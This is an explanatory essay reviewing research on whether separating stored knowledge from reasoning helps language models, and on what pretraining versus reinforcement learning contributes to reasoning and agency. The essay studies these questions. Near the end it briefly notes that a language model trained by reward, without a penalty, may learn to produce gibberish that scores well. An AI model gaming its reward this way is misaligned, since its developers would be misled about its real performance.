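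Karpathy made the best-known version of the claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that pretraining does two unrelated things, filling a model with knowledge and building the internal routines that make it intelligent. He thinks the knowledge probably holds models back, because they rely on it even in situations unlike anything on the internet. He wants researchers to remove much of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

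He compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in its prompt to working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its prompt.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen also aims to reduce memorisation, but with enormous models of several trillion parameters. He suggests training them for relatively few steps on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step of gradient descent, would repeatedly rise to high values. He thinks this would "catapult" a model out of solutions that rely on memorised detail and into ones that generalise. The model would perform badly until near the end of training and would never memorise much of its data.

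Branwen's argument rests largely on a comparison with people. Language models can recite a page after training on it once, which hardly any human can do after one reading, yet people generalise more reliably. Kim Peek, who memorised books from infancy, could not explain many common proverbs. But Branwen acknowledges that, in experiments on human memory, remembering more seems to help people understand and generalise. He rates the whole proposal "unlikely" and suggests testing it on arithmetic and on classifying small images, including examples designed to fool a network.

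### Can knowledge be separated from intelligence?

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He accepts that carrying unnecessary knowledge uses computing power, but doubts that knowledge hinders thinking. He says that a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb", as young people often are.

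Looking facts up doesn't entirely solve this problem, because someone who has never heard of a theorem won't think to search for it. Knowledge and skill can also be hard to separate inside a network. When Merullo and colleagues removed the components that few texts relied on, their model recited less memorised text but also got worse at arithmetic.

Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagree about one of Karpathy's examples. While writing a small chatbot program, Karpathy used his own code to coordinate training across several processors, and the AI models helping him kept trying to replace it with the standard version. Karpathy thinks they had memorised too much from the internet. Mowshowitz has noticed the same habit, but considers it reasonable for a model to expect the standard version. In his view, the fault is that the model can't set this expectation aside when told otherwise. If he is right,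 developers could fix the problem without removing any knowledge.

Branwen's proposal suggests a reply to Mowshowitz, that the harm comes from memorising early in training. Extra facts might help a model that has already learned to generalise, as they help an educated adult. But a model that memorises its first examples could get stuck on a poor solution. Branwen points out that people forget almost all of their early childhood, whereas Peek and other savants seem not to.

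### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to query a database for facts. They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to do the same for about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This gave them a database of 54.6 million facts and a corpus with a query inserted before each fact.

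For example, in "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", a database query for his birth date, followed by the reply, comes just before the date. The loss covers the query and the rest of the sentence, but not the reply. The model can copy the date from the reply, so memorising the date would do little to reduce the loss.

The group trained four models with 124 million to 382 million parameters and compared each with an ordinary model trained on the same text without queries. These are the results for the largest pair, in per cent.

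| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements in biographies it writes | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Completing short factual statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Questions about rare facts (PopQA) | 22.7 | 50.8 | not given |

With the database, the model wrote biographies nearly as accurate as those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 34.0. Without the database, it completed about three-quarters as many factual statements as the ordinary model, so it had still stored quite a lot of facts.

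Perplexity on held-out text fell from 7.7 to 6.1, even when the group included the queries the model had to write. But this measure leaves out the database's replies, so the model didn't have to predict many of the facts that are hardest for an ordinary model to predict.

Zhao and colleagues expected the model to use its spare capacity for language and reasoning, but on five tests of language understanding it did only about as well as the ordinary model. They did not test reasoning on new problems. At 10 bits per fact, the database holds about 550 million bits, which would fill most of a 382-million-parameter model that stored 2 bits per parameter. But eight passes through Wikipedia are too few to memorise most rare facts, and the ordinary model's low scores suggest that it had not memorised them, so there may have been little capacity to free.

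### Hiding the names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed facts from the training text by using a program to replace each name it recognised with a label such as "PERSON467". The label for a name stayed the same within a document but changed between documents. A model could still learn how biographies work, but not where any particular person was born. The program missed 10 to 13 per cent of names and left numbers and dates unchanged.

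The researchers trained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 2.5 billion tokens, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on up to 20 billion. Each had a counterpart trained on the original text. Because the models had trained on so little text, the researchers trained them further on examples from each test before scoring them. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens.

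| Test | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Facts without supporting text (LAMA) | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| Questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD) | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Checking a claim against evidence (FEVER) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several steps (StrategyQA) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

The model forgot nearly all its facts and used supplied text better. Its pretraining loss was also much higher, partly because random labels are unpredictable.

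The last two rows aren't clear evidence of better reasoning, because the researchers also supplied relevant information for those tests. They also replaced names in the test questions with labels, which may have made some questions easier. A model can copy a label as a single token, but may have to write a name such as "Los Angeles, California" over several. When the researchers gave the model FEVER questions with the real names, its score fell from 93.8 to 89.6. The labels can't explain much of the gain on PIQA, which asks about everyday tasks and rarely mentions names, so PIQA is the study's best hint of improved reasoning.

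Further experiments with the 1.7-billion-parameter model test more directly whether forgetting facts caused the improvement. "Commonsense" in the table is the average score on three tests, including StrategyQA and PIQA.

| Training text | Facts without supporting text | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.1 | 55.6 |
| Random tokens hidden | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Half the names replaced | 20.9 | 55.9 |
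| Three-quarters replaced | 9.0 | 58.4 |
| All recognised names replaced | 2.9 | 60.8 |
| Original, then all recognised names replaced | 28.5 | 58.9 |

Forgetting facts does not seem to be enough to improve reasoning. The model trained with half the names replaced lost over a third of its recall, but its commonsense score rose by only 0.3 points. The model in the last row kept most of its facts, yet its gain was nearly two-thirds of the largest. It had received extra training, and practice with labels may also have mattered more than what it forgot.

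The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's figures don't all agree. For example, one appendix gives a score of 69.2 on CommonsenseQA, the third commonsense test, but no model in the main results scores above 48.3.

### Giving facts a memory of their own

Another approach keeps a model's facts but stores them outside the parameters it uses for everything else. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) sorts 3.2 billion web documents into nested topics and gives each topic its own block of parameters. For each document, the model loads only the blocks for that document's topics, which add about a tenth to the model's size. Text about football therefore doesn't change the blocks that store facts about chemistry.

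With these blocks, a 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 54.9 per cent on tests of specific knowledge, compared with 51.3 per cent with one general-purpose block of the same size for every topic. The scores were almost identical on common-knowledge tests, which include reading comprehension and working out what pronouns refer to.

To see whether moving facts out had improved the rest of the network, the researchers tested a 410-million-parameter model with only its general-purpose block. It scored 55.5 per cent on the common-knowledge tests, compared with 53.2 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. This fits the idea that rare facts had been taking up room, although the 50 million parameters added by the general-purpose block may also have helped. They left improvements in reasoning to future work.

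Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did test reasoning, with much larger models. The researchers, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, focused on the computation a model uses to recall things. A transformer has no table in which to look up a familiar phrase, so it computes the phrase's meaning over several layers. In an example they take from earlier work, a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents only the country at first, and doesn't represent Diana herself until about the sixth layer.

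Their module, Engram, provides such a table:

1. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn each sequence into row numbers in a large table, and fetch those rows. Each row is a list of numbers learned in training.
3. Compare the rows with the model's current internal state, and reduce their influence if they don't fit the context.
4. Add the result to the model's internal state.

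The researchers put Engram in two of a model's 30 layers. Their baseline was a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters, of which it used 3.8 billion for each token. They gave one Engram model a table of 5.7 billion parameters and cut the number of specialised experts in each layer from 72 to 55 to keep the total the same. They gave another a table of 18.5 billion parameters. They trained all three models on the same 262 billion tokens.

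| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

With the smaller table, the model improved more on reasoning puzzles than on factual recall, and it also improved at mathematics and programming. This is the strongest evidence so far that giving a model a separate place to store memorised material can help it with new problems. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the finished model, it kept only 29 per cent of its trivia score but 81 to 93 per cent of its reading comprehension scores. They warn that this test may exaggerate how much the model depended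 on the table, because it had never trained without one.

In Engram, the models with a table knew slightly more than the one without, so the paper doesn't support the idea that knowledge itself harms reasoning. It supports the narrower claim that recalling familiar material uses layers that could be doing something else. The internal state at the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled that at about the twelfth layer of the baseline, as if the model had become deeper. Much of what the table handles isn't factual knowledge. It responds strongly to stock phrases such as "By the way" as well as to names such as "Alexander the Great".

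Some of the gain may also have come from using fewer experts. Nakamura's group found that mixture-of-experts models did worse at mathematics when they had too many parameters for their training text, and did best at about 20 tokens per parameter. The baseline here had only about 10. Testing a model with 55 experts and no table would show how much the table itself contributed.

The last column shows that a larger memory table didn't help with everything, though Cheng and colleagues think the larger model needed more training. In smaller models with a fixed number of parameters, loss was lowest when the table took 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that a model doesn't use on every token. Beyond that, replacing more experts with memory made predictions worse.

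Several later designs build on Engram. *Lngram* (2026) looks up patterns in a model's internal states instead of its tokens, and also reports better reasoning, which it attributes to greater effective depth. *FactorEngram* (2026) improved on both Engram and an ordinary transformer overall, most of all at finding information in long texts, but only in models with 340 million and 1 billion parameters. According to *NGM* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model uses a similar table.

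### When memorising helps

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether early memorisation does lasting harm. Cohen and colleagues' model did better when they replaced names from the start of training than when they began with the original text, as expected if early memorisation is harmful. But beginning with the original text also gave the model less practice with labels, which could explain the difference.

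Pouransari and colleagues found evidence against the idea that early memorisation traps a model in a poor solution. They trained one 160-million-parameter model with separate memory blocks from the start, and added the blocks to another only after 1.1 trillion of its 2.2 trillion training tokens. Until then, the second model had to store any facts in its own parameters, yet it finished ahead on both specific and common knowledge. With only their general-purpose blocks, the second model scored 47.9 per cent on common-knowledge tests and the first scored 46.6. These are small differences in small models. Zucchet and colleagues also found that showing a model facts about a few people often in early training helped it develop a general way of recalling facts about everyone.

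Many problems also require knowledge that the question doesn't supply. The OLMo models could not properly judge which of two countries was larger without recalling the area of each, and the small models that inferred family relationships needed enough capacity to store the facts they combined.

In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra stored knowledge helps with scientific reasoning. They added lookup memories like Engram's to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and gave the models biology and chemistry problems. On questions about laboratory procedures, memory raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46 to 53 per cent. But when they added it to a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained further for the task, accuracy on the same questions fell from 60 to 39 per cent.

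Bi and colleagues found that memory could supply a missing fact in one problem and disrupt reasoning that was already correct in another. They then built a system that uses features of each question to decide whether to switch the memory on, in which layers and how strongly. With this system, the further-trained Qwen3-8B scored 61 per cent on the laboratory questions, about the same as without memory. It scored 41 per cent on putting the steps of a procedure in the right order, compared with 39 per cent without memory.

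## Does predicting text teach agency, or does later training supply it?

Pretraining rewards a model for learning about people's goals, because knowing what a writer wants helps predict what they will write next. But a model usually doesn't choose its own actions and learn from their results until later training. Experiments that try to separate the two contributions suggest that pretraining supplies most of the component skills. Later training makes a model use those skills reliably and, under some conditions, combine them in ways it couldn't before. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming puzzles, so applying it to agency over long tasks is partly guesswork.

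### Modelling an agent and acting as one

The strong part of the commenter's case to Ruthenis is that agency shapes so much text that learning it improves prediction. Suppose a tenant writes six emails to get a deposit back, starting politely, then quoting the contract, then threatening to go to court. A model that has inferred what she wants can predict each email better than one that hasn't, and the same skill helps with diaries, negotiations and novels.

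Tracking a writer's goal could be a very good use of a model's parameters. If it saved a twentieth of a bit on one token in ten, it would lower the loss by 0.005 bits per token, as much as half a million facts like the minor composer's birth year. Those facts would take up about 2.5 million parameters, so a model with no spare capacity should learn to track goals if it can do so with fewer. These savings are invented, but goals are common enough in text that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

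The language model learns a model of the tenant this way. To act for her, it would have to decide for itself what to write in the fourth email, read a reply that nobody had written in advance, and notice if the third email had been a mistake. It would also have to continue from its own mistakes, which never happens in pretraining. A good predictor may do this badly, because human writing that starts out muddled often stays muddled.

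Text also leaves out much of what an agent needs to learn. Han and colleagues call most of the web "passive data". A page may give a mathematical problem and its answer without the working, and a record of a Go game shows the moves but not the reasons for them. Published proofs omit failed attempts. Some text, such as support threads and bug reports, records mistakes and corrections, but long sequences of actions, each with its result, are much rarer than finished work.

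Pretraining also teaches a model to predict what a writer would say, which may not be the right answer. If a document begins "The crew of the *Mary Celeste* vanished because", the most likely continuation is a familiar theory or an admission that nobody knows. A model that had worked out the truth would still have a lower loss if it predicted the familiar theory. Presenting the document as an encyclopedia from 2100 doesn't help much, because nearly all existing text presented that way is fiction. Further training on questions and answers changes whom the model imitates, but those answers are also limited to what their writers knew.

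A model can't run experiments while it is learning to predict text. If hospital records show that patients who took a drug recovered more often, the drug may work, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients. An agent could find out whether the drug works by assigning it at random. A model that only reads the records may have to divide its probability between the two explanations, however well it predicts the text.

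### Why successful agents don't settle it

Agents built on language models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and prove theorems that mathematicians had not yet proved. But their developers first train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord credits this stage with dramatic improvements in reasoning and the pursuit of goals.

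The difference can be large even on simple tasks. Han and colleagues gave models the rules of an obscure programming language and asked for programs that print a two-letter word. With one worked example, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Its o1 model, which had extensive reinforcement learning, succeeded 71 per cent of the time, though it almost never managed to sort a list of five items. Reinforcement learning may have taught o1 to reason about unfamiliar rules, or it may have got o1 to use an ability it had already learned in pretraining.

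### Many attempts at the same problem

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. A problem counted as solved if any of the k attempts succeeded, a measure called pass@k. If reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model never solves, however many attempts it gets.

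Reinforcement learning could also make a model succeed more often on a single attempt but less often over many. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 3 per cent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its success rate on a single attempt rises from 3 to 60 per cent, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from 98 to 60 per cent.

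Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME, a difficult competition for American school students, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

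Lucky guesses could explain some of these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school word problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Guessing is even less of a concern for the programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests for a program.

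The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the group checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts the two were given. This evidence suggests that imitating a better reasoner's text can teach a model new methods, while reinforcement learning mostly selects among the methods it already has.

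Selection may still matter a great deal for agency. An agent can rarely try a task 128 times or tell which attempt worked. On a long task, its chance of finishing also depends heavily on its reliability at each step. Reinforcement learning could therefore turn a base model that almost never finishes such tasks into a useful agent without teaching it any new steps.

### Problems the base model never solves

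Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@k (the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts) can hide new abilities. During reinforcement learning, the model typically makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If even one succeeds, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success, so more training on that problem can't improve its pass@256. The extra training can still make the model's solutions less varied, and the model may then solve fewer other problems.

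The group trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of competition mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent with one attempt, and fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent with 256. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model outperformed the base model on difficult tests with 256 attempts.

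Longer training may also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mainly taught a model to format its answers correctly. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even when the scoring ignored formatting. The paper also examines 29 school problems that a trained model got right but a base model got wrong when giving its most probable answer. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it already solved them on 23.5 per cent of single attempts, so they were not far outside its ability.

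Reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model almost never solves. The usual method compares the model's attempts at a problem and favours the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from the score. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

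One remedy is to give the model correct solutions that it did not produce itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, and trained it to imitate worked solutions to about 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The models apparently learned new methods by predicting the text of the worked solutions, and reinforcement learning then made those methods reliable.

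Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the same limit in *RL Grokking Recipe* with families of artificial programming problems, including some that the pretrained model failed on every attempt. They conclude that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely".

### Varying each stage separately

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most of these base models were trained on, so a method that looks new may have been in the training text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing all the training data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic stories that each took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths, and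 counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on familiar problems, those with 2 to 10 operations, as Yue and colleagues had found, but it never increased the number of these problems that a model could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just past the pretraining range, did enable the models to solve more of those problems, and more problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. Training on problems that were much too hard worked less well.

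A second experiment varied the pretraining data. It included long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings. If school problems made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer what they had learned to the school setting. At 1 per cent, they succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining had to cover the basics of a setting, but a small amount was enough for the models to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning.

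The group also divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and further next-token prediction on worked problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that length, a mix of mostly prediction and a little reinforcement learning gave the best results on a single attempt, so prediction can teach longer reasoning when the text spells it out. More reinforcement learning was better on problems longer than any in either stage.

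Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, are more sceptical about what gets assembled. They used arithmetic puzzles in which the model must find either the result of several steps or, given the result, the starting number. The first kind is easier to solve forwards and the second backwards. They trained some models to imitate one method and others to imitate both on puzzles of 2 to 5 steps, then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles of 6 to 9 steps.

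Models that had learned only the forward method levelled off at about 60 per cent, and those that had learned only the backward method at about 50 per cent. Models that had learned both at first picked between them at random, but quickly rose to at least 95 per cent by matching the method to the puzzle. They also became more accurate at carrying out each method, but the researchers saw no new method appear.

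Whether a new combination of skills counts as a new ability depends partly on how ability is defined. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat longer chains of familiar steps as an improvement to an old strategy, while Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, regard composing known skills as acquiring a new one. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle expressions with unfamiliar shapes and with more numbers than in training. They learned to combine two small calculations before they could manage long chains, and some kinds of chain remained difficult.

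Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning can improve it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. In the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school word problems from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs at this stage brought no improvement.

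Reinforcement learning applied directly to these early models improved results both with one attempt and with 32. When the models had first learned to imitate worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning improved results with one attempt but slightly worsened them with 32. The decline that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore depend on earlier training, although their mathematical models had no separate imitation stage and they allowed many more attempts. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did.

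### How much can a model learn from a score?

Ord estimates that late in pretraining each token gives a model about 3 bits of information to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive only a score for success or failure. That score provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. On long tasks, an attempt may run to a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to 0.000001 bits per token. The score provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

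These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the pretraining figure is probably much too high. Most of those 3 bits are entropy. Ord checks the figure against GPT-4, assuming a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and about 30 bits per parameter. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-4 could store only 0.36 bits per training token. That is still 3,600 times the reinforcement learning figure for attempts of 10,000 tokens.

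Some bits are also more useful than others, as Ord acknowledges. Knowing whether a plan worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' puzzles, the models that knew both methods only had to learn which method suited each of two kinds of puzzle. That rule takes two bits to state, and learning it accounted for most of their improvement.

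Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how few choices matter in a written solution. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model and its reinforcement-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solution, but the researchers could replace the base model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded.

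| How the solution was written | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

Borrowing about 4 per cent of the tokens from the model trained with reinforcement learning recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. This suggests that the base model could produce most of a solution once a few tokens had been chosen for it. It doesn't measure how much information reinforcement learning had stored, because the researchers had to consult the trained model at every token to know when to borrow from it.

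Some of those decisions concern self-correction. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. The base model evidently had some ability to reconsider, but inserting such words into its output by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining gives a model its breadth. He expects abilities to improve where developers train them and to spread less to other areas than they did when pretraining drove progress. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed scores on six other tests. But a habit such as checking whether a plan is working could be useful in many areas, and tests of knowledge and common sense might not detect it.

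### Rewards from the beginning

Han and colleagues want reinforcement learning to come first. They compare current practice to AlphaGo, which learned Go by imitating human games and then improved by playing. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. They suspect that predicting human text likewise leaves a model in a "local minimum", a set of habits that later training can't easily undo.

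The researchers tested this on a small Go board. A program trained only by reward won every game against one trained to imitate the top 100 human players. It also won 66 per cent of games against a program trained first by imitation and then by reward, and 92 per cent when a stronger penalty kept that program close to its imitation of humans. The researchers expect programs trained by reward to end up equally good with or without initial imitation if there is no penalty and training is unlimited. But they consider the penalty hard to avoid in language models, which may otherwise learn to produce gibberish that scores well.

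They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recognise perpendicular vectors. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89 to 93 per cent. When the model first learned to imitate bare answers, its accuracy fell to 80 per cent and it stopped working through the steps. This is a reason to be cautious about training on answers without reasoning, but it doesn't test replacing pretraining, because both versions started from a pretrained model.

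The analogy with Go is weakest at the start of training. When two programs play Go at random, one of them still wins, so they can learn from the first game. A language model that writes at random almost never earns a reward, because a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, while many things people want from an agent, such as good advice, have no reliable automatic check.

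Han and colleagues recognise the problem of finding a first reward. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, then gradually moving to language. Facts would sit in a separate memory, much as in Karpathy's cognitive core. They concede that the reasoning learned this way might not transfer to language and that the training could cost too much. Bansal and colleagues' early models suggest the less drastic alternative of training on a small amount of text first, since a few billion tokens were sometimes enough for training with rewards to start working.

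Developers may not have to choose one method or the other. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that a suitable form of reinforcement learning is itself a kind of next-token prediction:

gradient of log(probability of success) = average, over the model's successful attempts, of the gradient of log(probability of that attempt)

The model learns to predict its own successes, just as it learned to predict other people's text, but now it writes the training data and a check filters it. The group used this to combine ordinary text, worked solutions and a model's own successes in one training process. Models with 124 million parameters solved more reasoning puzzles when trained on this mixture than when trained in separate stages with the same total computation. Even with the mixture, the models began making their own attempts only after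 pretraining on text.
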